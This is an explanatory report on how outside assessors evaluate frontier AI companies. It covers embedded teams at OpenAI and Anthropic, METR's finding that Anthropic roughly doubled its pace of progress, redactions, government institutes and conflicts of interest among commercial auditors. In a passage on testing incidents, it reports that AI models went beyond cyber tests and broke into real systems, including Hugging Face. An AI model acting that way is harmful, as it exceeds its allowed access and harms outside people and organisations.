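Under an unusual rule, Apollo Research can't publish what an OpenAI employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo Research verifies it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that AI agents now write most of her team's tests. Apollo Research could look for proof in the company's records or ask OpenAI to confirm it. If OpenAI declines, Apollo Research can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule guards against rumours and honest mistakes, and the public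 can hold a company to a formal statement. But when no other proof exists, the rule lets OpenAI decide which remarks become evidence.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo Research's team must also involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who contacts them without OpenAI's advance approval. Such an employee therefore can't raise a complaint about the company with the assessors in confidence. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that interviews help assessors find their blind spots, and that none of the four organisations can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

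Mowshowitz considers all four organisations credible choices and welcomes the programme, since nobody forced OpenAI to start it. But he finds that it falls short of what chief executive Sam Altman promised. Transluce agrees that its own part falls short, and says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz also thinks Goodfire's work looks like ordinary contract work, and cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Goodfire's help with debugging may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it will mostly advise the company, whereas an independent assessor's main job is to inform everyone else.

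### What a delay costs

According to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them, and made this one of seven principles it set out in September. Security researchers often give software makers time for the same reason: attackers can exploit a published flaw until someone repairs it.

The argument for delay doesn't apply to capability scores, which give the company nothing to repair. They also go out of date quickly. If the time horizon of the best models doubles every 3.6 months, as METR's recent results suggest, a three-month delay means the best horizon will be almost 80% longer by the time the public reads the figure. A contract could allow delays for dangerous flaws and still let assessors publish capability scores immediately.

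### Why companies keep secrets

Anthropic says it does not publish everything because some information could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of its computing power and training. When it redacted much of the evidence behind METR's November assessment, it told METR that it wanted to protect information that "could accelerate other AI developers".

People who fear rapid AI progress also have a reason to accept that argument. If Anthropic has found a way to make AI research much faster, publishing the method could help every rival go faster too. But the same secrecy protects Anthropic's lead, and an outsider can't tell how much each motive contributed to a particular redaction. An assessor who has seen the material can judge this better, which is one reason to let it object and to report any disagreement.

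Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, raises an objection that goes beyond any single redaction. She considers it premature to talk of "verifying" and "auditing", because researchers have no settled methods for finding out whether powerful AI systems might escape human control, and companies rarely make standardised claims that an outsider could confirm or refute. An accountant can sign off a company's books in a sentence because readers know which rules the accountant applied. AI has no such rules, so readers who can't see the evidence are just trusting the assessor's judgement in place of the company's. Cotra works for METR but writes in a personal capacity.

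Assessors also have secrets to protect, such as held-out problems that they need to keep from the developer. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that effective outside testing requires privacy for both sides, and considers cryptographic and hardware methods of providing it. OpenAI has given some outside testers access to its models without keeping the testers' data. Embedded work makes this protection harder because the assessor brings its tests onto the developer's machines.

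### Can assessors keep a secret?

A company that shares an unreleased model also has to trust the assessor's security. METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. It gives each unreleased model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and only researchers evaluating that model can see its answers. METR also warns its staff that a calendar entry on a meeting-room screen or a bet on a public prediction market could reveal which company is about to release a model.

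METR's staff may comment on AI companies only on the basis of public information. They should not even say that no company is close to a particular ability, because a confident denial could reveal what they have seen. These rules are sensible, but they prevent some of the best-informed people in the field from sharing what they know. For example, a METR researcher who has tested an unreleased model can't correct a journalist who underestimates it.

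The precautions have not prevented every intrusion. In March 2026, attackers stole a key METR used to access public models and spent a substantial amount of METR's credit. In May, others probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR (2026) believes nobody obtained sensitive information, but it called both incidents near-misses and increased its spending on security.

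Testing itself has caused more serious trouble. The UK AI Security Institute deliberately left internet access on while it tested the hacking skills of Claude Mythos 5, with the usual cybersecurity safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the test in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. The institute no longer leaves internet access on by default. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) traces four further break-ins to tests that a single outside partner had built. In its setup, the partner told Claude that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected Claude to the internet. OpenAI (2026) disclosed that two of its testing partners had found similar incidents.

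Companies can reasonably demand better security from outsiders after this, but outsiders aren't the only weak point, since OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face. Moving assessments inside the company may help prevent leaks. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* argues that embedded assessors can get deeper access under stronger security controls.

### Is dependent access better than none?

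Companies can end access whenever a contract runs out, unless a law requires them to grant it. An assessor that embarrasses one company might lose access to that company's next model, and other companies might hesitate to let it in. In a comment below METR's report, a reader concludes that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation.

That was probably true of the pilot in early 2026, but a company's needs can change. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI and Anthropic had public promises to keep, and Anthropic had signed a White House accord in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. If METR had walked out of Anthropic's offices that autumn, people would have asked why. A well-known assessor has some bargaining power at such moments, but a new, unknown one has very little.

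The main reply to the critics is that the public would know less if assessors refused imperfect terms. Anthropic's first search missed one of its four break-ins, which it found only because it was collecting records to share with METR. Despite its redactions, METR's November assessment gave outsiders an estimate of how fast AI research was accelerating inside Anthropic, which NPR reports caused concern in the field. METR could not have made that estimate with only a customer account.

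This reply justifies accepting limited access, but not overstating it. A company can point to its embedded assessors as a sign of openness even if they saw little. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such programmes may achieve little if assessors lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on the company's decisions. The length of the work matters too. Transluce's pilot lasts only six weeks, whereas GovAI recommends continuous assessment with detailed public reports at least every quarter.

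Some improvements would not require companies to reveal any secrets. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI declined, so readers will know what it could not examine. METR tentatively planned to repeat its four-company study in late 2026, and it could announce the participants at the start so that no company could withdraw unnoticed. However, a company with something to hide might then decline to join.

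## What did METR find when it worked inside Anthropic?

On 5 November 2026, METR published the closest look outsiders have had at how fast a developer is improving its models. It concluded that Anthropic was probably progressing about twice as fast as in 2024 and most of 2025, and that AI accounted for most of the increase. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR asked whether the growth of Anthropic's capabilities had sped up and, if so, how much of the change came from AI. The second question concerns AI research acceleration, the factor by which using AI speeds up a developer's AI progress.

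### Eleven weeks of records and interviews

METR's work inside Anthropic ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR held about 15 interviews with Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training computation, headcount and AI use. It also saw Anthropic's forecasts of a future model's performance. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free tokens, the units of text by which companies meter the use of their models, and METR used most of them to analyse the data.

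METR did not test the unreleased models itself. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR neither asked for nor received access to them and worked from Anthropic's own scores, so any fault in Anthropic's tests would carry over into METR's estimate.

The records did include the date on which each model became available to most of Anthropic's staff, which outsiders normally don't know. Suppose a company finishes two models a year apart but takes six months to release the first and only one month to release the second. The releases would be seven months apart, so a chart of release dates would make progress look 1.7 times as fast as it was. Dating models by when staff got access avoids this error and allows the chart to include models the company never released.

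Anthropic could decline individual requests. Midway through METR's work, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached a conclusion about the split. METR also disclosed that one member of its team had a conflict of interest, having discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

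### Two years of progress in one

Anthropic tracks its models with AECI, its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimates that AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic's models therefore gained about as much on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years before it.

In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a user of the discussion forum LessWrong puts the recent slope of METR's published graph at about 29 points a year. Dividing by 1.9 gives an earlier pace of about 15 points a year, so an advance that used to take Anthropic a year would now take a little over six months. Nearly doubling the speed of progress doesn't mean that the models are twice as capable.

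The table shows how much the estimate varies between analyses. For each pace, the last column shows how many months it would have taken at the earlier pace to make 12 months' progress.

| Analysis | Pace compared with before | Progress in 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 times | 23 months |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 times | 18 to 34 months |
| Other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times | 13 to 35 months |
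| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times | 17 months |

The confidence interval understates the uncertainty because, as Brinsa explains, it covers only the error in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. The estimate also depends on an assumption about how task difficulty is distributed. That assumption stretches some parts of the scale and compresses others, which is the problem of unequal units that Lewis raised. Different assumptions produce most of the range from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR found that most of them fit the data about equally well.

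At a factor of 1.1, Anthropic would hardly have sped up at all, so the benchmark scores alone can't establish a doubling. METR also relied on other evidence, much of it secret. Most of the team settled on "around twice", while METR itself allowed for anything from 1.3 to three times.

METR gives two possible explanations for the lower figure for all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would mean that its own series overstates the later rise and 1.4 is closer to the true figure. Or other companies may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, which would make Anthropic's series the better guide. METR has not published anything that settles which explanation is right.

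A single exceptionally good model could also be mistaken for a lasting change of pace. Mowshowitz concedes that the public models alone are compatible with one jump at Claude Mythos and no other change. The unreleased models are evidence against that explanation because they continue along the steeper line. Including them raised the estimate to 1.9 times the old pace, from about 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic system card. However, when dprkay redrew the graph, a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.6 to 1.7 times the old one also fitted well. dprkay suspects that the doubling is real but recent, and that the pace was closer to 1.5 times the old one for much of 2026.

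### How much of the speed-up came from AI?

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but considers this estimate substantially uncertain. If 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9 came from AI, then AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1 + 0.8 × 0.9, or about 1.7. If the share were 50%, the factor would be 1.45.

Nobody can measure the share directly, because that would require knowing how fast Anthropic would have progressed over the same year with the same people and chips but without AI. In its trial with programmers, METR could randomly assign tasks to be done with or without AI, but it can't rerun a company's year without AI. It had to rule out other causes where the data allowed and weigh what the staff said about the rest.

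METR is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration, although models usually improve when developers train them with more computation. Hiring is harder to rule out. By dprkay's count, two of the 11 researchers METR quotes mentioned it, and one of them thought it was the biggest factor. A third researcher's favoured explanation appears in the published text only as a redacted "non-AI factor". Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much of the acceleration was due to AI.

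In the interviews, one researcher did describe a way AI could have this effect. People used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, the researcher said, and they now try far more ideas. The gain depends on what else limits the work. If an idea takes two days to program and 28 days to train, cutting the programming to half a day shortens the whole cycle by only 5%. For an experiment that trains overnight, the same saving cuts the cycle by more than half. METR reported finding no bottleneck, such as a shortage of computing power or data, holding back Anthropic's progress, but Anthropic redacted the details.

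METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help. Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" suggesting that it might soon be able to. The speed-up METR describes therefore comes mainly from people working with AI.

The most developed rival explanation comes from *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (nostalgebraist, 2024), a thread begun in 2024 that later discussed METR's assessment. On the public Epoch Capabilities Index, OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in the second half of 2024, when it introduced models that reason before they answer. Anthropic's rate doubled in late 2025, which the public scores show without any internal data. nostalgebraist suggests that the second doubling may have had the same cause as the first, large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, which may have reached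 Anthropic later. Nobody attributed OpenAI's 2024 speed-up to AI coding agents, because the agents of that time were too weak.

METR accepts part of this. It thinks factors other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025, but its 80% figure applies to October 2026. The initial boost from a new training method might have faded by then, leaving AI assistance to keep the pace high. But OpenAI's pace stayed high after 2024 without much help from agents, so a new method can evidently sustain faster progress for some time. METR may have a good answer in the evidence it could not publish, but the public version gives little reason to prefer 80% to, say, 50%.

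Later data should help separate the two explanations. If a new training method caused the change, Anthropic's pace should stay level or slow as the method's gains run out. If AI caused it, the pace should rise further as the models get better at research, unless a new obstacle appears.

### Twelve times faster at a desk

In informal Slack polls, Anthropic staff voted with emoji on how much the company's best internal model sped up their own work. The average answer in October was about 12 times. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. That caution is justified, because programmers in METR's earlier trial expected AI to save them time but lost time instead. Even accurate answers would describe each person's own output, not how fast the company produces better models.

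Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the two numbers are nevertheless compatible. Cotra works for METR but took no part in the assessment and has not seen the redacted material. She notes that models improve through better algorithms as well as more computation. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of progress a year, for a total of two. If the total doubles to four while computation still contributes one, algorithms must now contribute three, so algorithmic progress has tripled. Cotra uses a factor of two to three to allow for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it.

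Researchers need computing power for experiments as well as their own labour. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, so that the rate of algorithmic progress, A, depends on labour, L, and experimental computing power, K, as

A ∝ L^(1/2) × K^(1/2)

If K grows no faster than before, multiplying A by r requires multiplying labour by r². Multiplying A by two to three therefore requires four to nine times as much effective labour. Researchers are also using up the easy ideas faster, which makes new ones harder to find. Cotra raises her estimate to about ten times for this reason, which is close to the figure from the polls.

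That agreement is weak support for either number, because the result depends heavily on the assumed exponent. Before the final adjustment, the same reasoning would give a factor of about three to five if labour counted for two-thirds of the outcome instead of half, and eight to 27 if it counted for one-third. The calculation does show that doubling overall progress would probably require speeding up the researchers much more than twofold, so the staff's answers are less absurd than they look.

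The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan had argued in September, before METR published, that automating tasks does not necessarily speed up progress. He observes that many software teams now have AI write nearly all their code, yet they release products only moderately faster, and it is unclear how much their users have gained. He also points out that science as a whole has slowed by most measures while individual scientists have become more productive. AI could slow science further if everyone consults similar models and ends up with similar ideas.

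METR's benchmark analysis answers part of this argument, because AECI measures the models Anthropic produced rather than how busy its researchers were. But AECI covers well-specified tasks that a program or another model can grade. Narayanan expects people will still be needed for the work between such tasks, which is hard to define and therefore hard to hand over. METR lists this gap in AECI's coverage among the reasons it may have overstated the acceleration.

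### What Anthropic had told the public

METR had been reviewing Anthropic's statements on this subject since the spring. In May it responded to a February report in which Anthropic argued that its models, up to and including Claude Opus 4.6, posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion, but mainly because of evidence from outside the report, including its own tests of Opus 4.6. It found the report's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, and METR thought the sample was too small and the answer options too coarse. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a "no".

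METR's broader complaint in May was that Anthropic had considered only full automation, when it could also be dangerous for AI to greatly speed up research while people still did part of the work. By November, METR was describing such a situation.

Anthropic did discuss partial acceleration in its next risk report, in August. Benzinga (2026) reported that Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI. Anthropic said it had become less confident of this because its most concrete tests were saturating.

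The private version of the report, which METR also read, was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and the company thought the true figure more likely to be lower than higher, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Brinsa reports that, by METR's estimate, one leading indicator in the private version implied a speed-up of 1.97 times. METR said that the public report understated the acceleration overall, and that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

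The factor of two matters because of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules on how much protection its models need. According to Cotra, the version in force since July sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Anthropic meets it when two conditions hold:

- Overall progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much to research.
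- AI automating research plausibly explains the increase, as opposed to growth in computation or other inputs.

In its second document of 5 November, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic wrote in the filing for its share sale, published the same week, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra concludes from METR's findings that Anthropic has already met that threshold.

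The wording of the threshold leaves room for disagreement. Anthropic's public statement in August was about the effect of AI alone, which was about 1.7 according to METR's October figures, so the statement may have been accurate. The threshold's first condition is about the overall pace, which METR puts at about two. It is also debatable whether AI "plausibly explains" the increase when a fifth of it has other causes. METR acknowledges that Anthropic's progress before October 2025, the baseline for comparison, may have been unusually slow. Measured against a faster baseline, the factor would be below two.

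METR's criticism changed between May and November because its access to Anthropic changed. In the spring it mostly had to judge whether Anthropic's evidence supported Anthropic's conclusion, while in the autumn it could compare the public wording with the company's private estimate. Readers of the August report still waited about 12 weeks for the correction. If METR is right about the pace, Anthropic made as much progress in those weeks as it would have made in almost six months at its 2024 and 2025 rate.

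### The missing evidence

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, but METR published a table of what it could and could not discuss. The withheld items include important intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. According to METR, some redactions are hard even to describe without revealing what was redacted.

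Readers can check some of the work using METR's graph of AECI scores, which dprkay could redraw and fit with other lines, and the public index, on which nostalgebraist found the same change of pace. As Anthropic releases more models, outsiders can also test whether their scores fit the steeper trend. They have no comparable way to check AI's 80% share or the absence of bottlenecks, although forecasts of when AI might take over AI research depend on both.

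METR also writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own staff and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine them. This ambiguity makes it riskier to accept METR's summary, since other experts, who can't see the evidence, might have read it differently. METR says the public has to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". It also notes that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies.

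Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its scaling policy, accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check, but repeated the company's argument that the details could help other developers go faster. He said many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, though it was hard to say exactly how much. His agreement shows that METR did not badly misread the company. It is weaker evidence that the estimate is right, because he and METR used the same internal data, and a company about to sell shares has little reason to dispute a finding that it is progressing quickly.

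Among METR's supporters, Cotra called the assessment the most important news about AI risk in the last couple of years. Mowshowitz found it credible but unsurprising. He would have preferred fewer redactions but accepted them as necessary for getting the assessment at all. He also urged the US Congress to subpoena the full version, as the journalist Kelsey Piper had suggested.

Liam Byrne (2026), who chairs the UK House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, wrote to Anthropic on 27 November to ask about the information omitted from METR's report. Pip White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but could not share the unredacted report or the omitted information, even with the committee. White accepted that this made METR's work hard to verify and called it a trade-off that the company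 was still assessing.

Byrne replied the same day that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies put competition ahead of public safety. He also pointed out that a case against publishing commercial secrets does not apply to showing them to a committee in confidence, and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

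## Would a government institute or a commercial auditor do it better?

The best argument for giving the job to governments is that a parliament can pass a law obliging AI companies to open their records, which no non-profit or auditing firm can do. Anthropic could refuse to show Liam Byrne's committee the full version of METR's assessment because his letter was a request, not a legal order. The best argument for commercial auditors is that they can grow, since fees and investors' money can pay for thousands of staff, while METR and Epoch AI rely mainly on donations.

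The table compares the three kinds of assessor as they stood in late 2026.

| | Non-profit | Government institute | Commercial auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Mostly donations | Taxes | Fees, often from the company it assesses |
| Legal powers | None | None of its own, though lawmakers could add them | None |
| Access to secrets | By agreement with each company | By agreement, plus classified information | By contract with the client |
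| Pay | Near AI companies' base salaries at METR | Civil service limits | Whatever fees and investors allow |
| Speed | At least one or two weeks for a METR time horizon | About a month for a recent US assessment | Depends on the contract |
| Freedom to publish | Wide for models on sale, narrower inside companies | Politicians or officials can stop publication | Often subject to the client's consent |
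| Main outside pressure | Donors, and companies that grant access | Elected politicians | Customers |

### The British institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a directorate of the British science and technology ministry. It opened in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, was renamed in early 2025 and has more than 100 technical staff. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), the institute's American counterpart gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of AISI's budget, which implies that AISI gets roughly $80 million. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million for AISI in October 2026. That month, Coefficient Giving granted Epoch AI more than twice the US centre's yearly budget.

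Even a well-funded state body has trouble matching the companies' salaries. AISI has advertised research posts at up to about £145,000, and the ordinary US federal pay scale stops just below $200,000. AISI has still hired senior people from the industry, such as Geoffrey Irving from Google DeepMind and Jade Leung from OpenAI, so some researchers will evidently accept less money for this work.

AISI cannot require developers to share their models, so it relies on their agreement. It also has a research partnership with Google DeepMind, one of the companies whose progress it follows. It therefore has some of the same reasons as METR to stay on good terms with developers.

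AISI is also close to ministers. In September 2026, the government made Leung both vice-chair of the institute and security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce (Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026)). Her two roles let her quickly take AISI's findings to the people who can act on them, but they also make it harder for outsiders to tell measurement from policy advice.

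AISI can still publish bad news. Its directors wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham on 29 November (de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*), and his office released the letter the next day. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports the institute's view that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that nobody has reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems. But Burnham was also warning about AI that day and seeking a G-20 deal on it, so the institute's view supported his case. Publishing a finding that embarrassed him would be a better test of the institute's independence.

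### Three names in three years

The US body also began in 2023 as an AI Safety Institute, under President Joe Biden. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement standards agency. After Donald Trump returned to office, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported that a draft announcement of a name change left the institute's responsibilities largely the same. MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand* reported that the final name, adopted on 3 June, dropped "safety" and made it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

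The US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* made the centre industry's main government contact for testing. In it, Lutnick said that people had used national security as a cover for "censorship and regulations". The statement directed the centre to focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, to compare American AI with that of adversaries, and to resist foreign rules that Washington considers burdensome.

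In autumn 2026, Trump began calling AI "Super Intelligence" (TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026)), and the centre got its third name. The duties listed in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* match those of 2025 almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI", whereas the first renaming came with new priorities.

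Those priorities affect what the public learns. Trump's AI Action Plan directs the centre to publish evaluations of Chinese frontier models, according to NIST. The plan also asks it to assess American systems, but doesn't direct it to publish those results. An administration that wants the United States to lead has an obvious reason to publicise a Chinese model's shortcomings. Even if every published number is accurate, the selection of results can mislead, as it can in a company's launch charts.

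The centre has also been unstable. In April 2026 it hired a director and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. According to *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026), the head of NIST took over as acting director. ABC News reports that the centre stopped publishing its research and that in August Congress began asking why. In October, *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (Reuters, 2026) relayed a report that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House and answer to two presidential advisers. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department.

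Critics of the move told the Associated Press that the White House might alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Others expected the move to bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. An assessor close to the president may get a larger budget and still lose control over what it publishes.

In June, a House committee advanced a bill to establish the centre in law and authorise its funding (Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026)). If the bill became law, it would be harder for a president to abolish or redefine the centre, though Congress would still set its budget each year.

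### A founder's account

Jake Taylor helped to set up the American effort in 2023. In *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, Taylor (2026) says its consortium of more than 200 organisations worked, spreading good practice in areas such as child safety and biodefence. "What we got wrong was placement," he writes. The government needed evaluation teams working inside and alongside the leading AI companies, but its small team lacked both the money and the access for this.

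He compares the problem with chip manufacturing. A factory that tests a silicon wafer only at the end of production finds out that it failed, but not which step went wrong. Measuring after every step lets the factory find the fault while it can still fix it. Most government tests of AI come at the end, when the developer has nearly finished the model.

Taylor wants Congress to fund embedded teams now, and the centre to publish some of its tests and keep others classified. The administration already uses a classified benchmark of hacking ability to determine which models count as "covered frontier models" under an executive order. One objection is that published tests show adversaries what to evade. Taylor replies that cryptographers settled this question decades ago: the algorithms that protect federal systems are public, and people trust them because anyone can try to break them.

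The comparison holds only in part, because a benchmark loses much of its value once developers can train on its questions, while a good cipher stays secure even when everyone knows how it works. The government could publish its methods, scoring rules and sample problems while keeping the other problems private, as ARC Prize does. Taylor also runs Axiomatic AI, a company that develops AI with trustworthy outputs and could gain if federal buyers demanded more verification.

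METR's team at Anthropic is close to what Taylor says the government should have had, except that METR needed the company's consent, which a federal team with a legal right of entry would not require.

### Two governments test one Chinese model

In the summer of 2026, both institutes tested GLM-5.2, a model that the Beijing company Z.ai had released on 16 June. Its weights are free to download, so neither government needed Z.ai's permission. Each compared it with earlier American models to estimate how far it lagged. The US results come from CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) and the British ones from AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

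| Test | Model with similar results | Approximate lag |
|---|---|---|
| US, overall ability | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 6 months |
| US, hacking | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| UK, short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| UK, simulated attack on a company network | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Just under 7 months |

AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks. The simulated attack had 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take an expert about 20 hours. AISI did not tune its test setup to the Chinese models, so it may have slightly underestimated them. The simulated network had no active defenders, which makes the exercise easier than an attack on a well-protected company.

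The two governments used different hacking tasks and both found a four-month lag, so the result is less likely to come from a flaw in one set of tasks. Their tests are not fully independent, because CAISI ran one of its two main hacking benchmarks with Inspect, testing software that AISI built. The estimates also depend on which subjects a test covers. For an earlier Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* gives a lag of about eight months across five subjects, while AISI found five months on short hacking tasks.

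CAISI also checked Z.ai's claim that GLM-5.2's coding ability was roughly between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. On PortBench, a test in which models rewrite programs in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Opus 4.8 scored 60.7%. CAISI found GLM-5.2 significantly weaker on this test than even the older Opus 4.6. PortBench is unpublished, so Z.ai could not have trained on it, but one benchmark isn't enough to judge how good a model is at programming in general.

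CAISI tested three of the American models with their system-level safeguards switched off, which ordinary customers can't do. But OpenAI had given outside testers a similar version of GPT-5, so a tester doesn't need to be a government body to get this access. CAISI also worked quickly. It finished its tests 22 days after the model's release and published nine days later, far faster than a typical academic paper.

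AISI's record on publication is less encouraging. It reports that the lag on hacking was six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025, based on internal test results it had not previously published. Officials may have used those results immediately, but independent forecasters had to wait until AISI published them.

### When the company being judged hires the judge

Credit rating agencies sell opinions on how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. Until about 1970, investors paid for these ratings. The agencies then began charging the companies that issued the bonds. This arrangement, called issuer-pays, meant that the agencies' income came from companies that wanted high ratings.

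In the 2000s, banks bundled thousands of home loans into bonds and needed top ratings to sell them. A bank could show a planned bond to several rating agencies and hire the one with the most favourable opinion. Suppose three honest agencies each have an independent 20% chance of mistakenly giving a weak bond the top grade. If the bank publishes only the best opinion, the chance of an undeserved top grade is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. Chatbot Arena scores can be inflated in the same way, without anyone lying, when a developer tests many private variants of a model and publishes only the best result.

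The agencies also had a reason to relax their standards, since a strict agency would lose business. The official US inquiry into the financial crisis found that 83% of the mortgage securities to which the agency Moody's gave its top grade in 2006 were later downgraded. The agencies' models contributed too, because they gave too little weight to the possibility that house prices would fall across the whole country at once.

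Ratings of ordinary company bonds proved much more reliable than ratings of mortgage bonds, although issuers paid for both. Thousands of companies issue bonds, so losing one client hardly hurts an agency, and decades of defaults show whether its ratings are accurate. Mortgage bonds came from a small number of banks that brought repeat business, and the most complicated ones had almost no track record. Having issuers pay for ratings is therefore most dangerous when there are few clients and mistakes take years to appear.

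A related conflict arises when an auditor sells its client other services. Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron, earned $52 million from it in 2000, more than half of it for non-audit work. Enron collapsed the next year after hiding large debts, and Andersen collapsed soon after. US lawmakers then barred auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit, transferred the choice of auditor from managers to independent directors, and created a public body to inspect auditors. The audited company still pays, so Enron shows that issuer-pays needs strict rules and outside inspection, but not that it can never work.

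### For-profit evaluators of AI

AI companies already hire for-profit evaluators such as Apollo Research. Irregular, a security company whose tests OpenAI and Anthropic have used, raised $80 million from investors in 2025, eight times the US centre's annual budget. Accenture, one of Anthropic's outside evaluators, has more than 700,000 employees.

Commercial auditors may be better able to supply the staff this work needs. If 20 developers each needed an embedded team of six, the size of METR's at Anthropic, the work would take 120 people with rare skills. A large firm can recruit and train them, open offices in several countries and borrow against future fees, while a non-profit has to find a donor first. Competing firms could also repeat each other's tests. Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues write in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* that private companies often attract specialists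 and can try new methods more freely than a cautious public agency.

But a large firm isn't necessarily good at testing frontier models. Most of Accenture's employees have never done it, and a firm has to compete with AI developers to hire people who can. AI evaluators also have few agreed rules, so a client can look for a convenient method as well as a lenient auditor.

Thurnherr and colleagues also worry that evaluators may soften their assessments to keep AI companies as customers. The market for AI evaluation looks more like the market for rating mortgage bonds than the one for rating company bonds, because evaluators get most of their work from a few developers and the methods are new. A bad assessment may also go unnoticed for years, or forever if the feared accident doesn't happen.

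Accenture has a further interest in Anthropic's success. In December 2025 the two companies announced a partnership to sell Claude to businesses, with plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on it. A damaging report on Claude could cost Accenture sales. US rules for financial auditors forbid most direct business relationships with an audit client, but no equivalent rule covers AI auditors. Nobody has shown that the partnership affected Accenture's findings, but a firm without such ties would be easier to trust.

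Public forecasts are also hard to sell, because nobody needs to pay for a chart that everyone can read for free. A firm can publish some data to attract customers, as commercial benchmarking companies do, but its most valuable results are the ones it can sell privately. It therefore has less reason than a non-profit to maintain a long public record, and may drop one that stops bringing in business.

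### Who should build which test?

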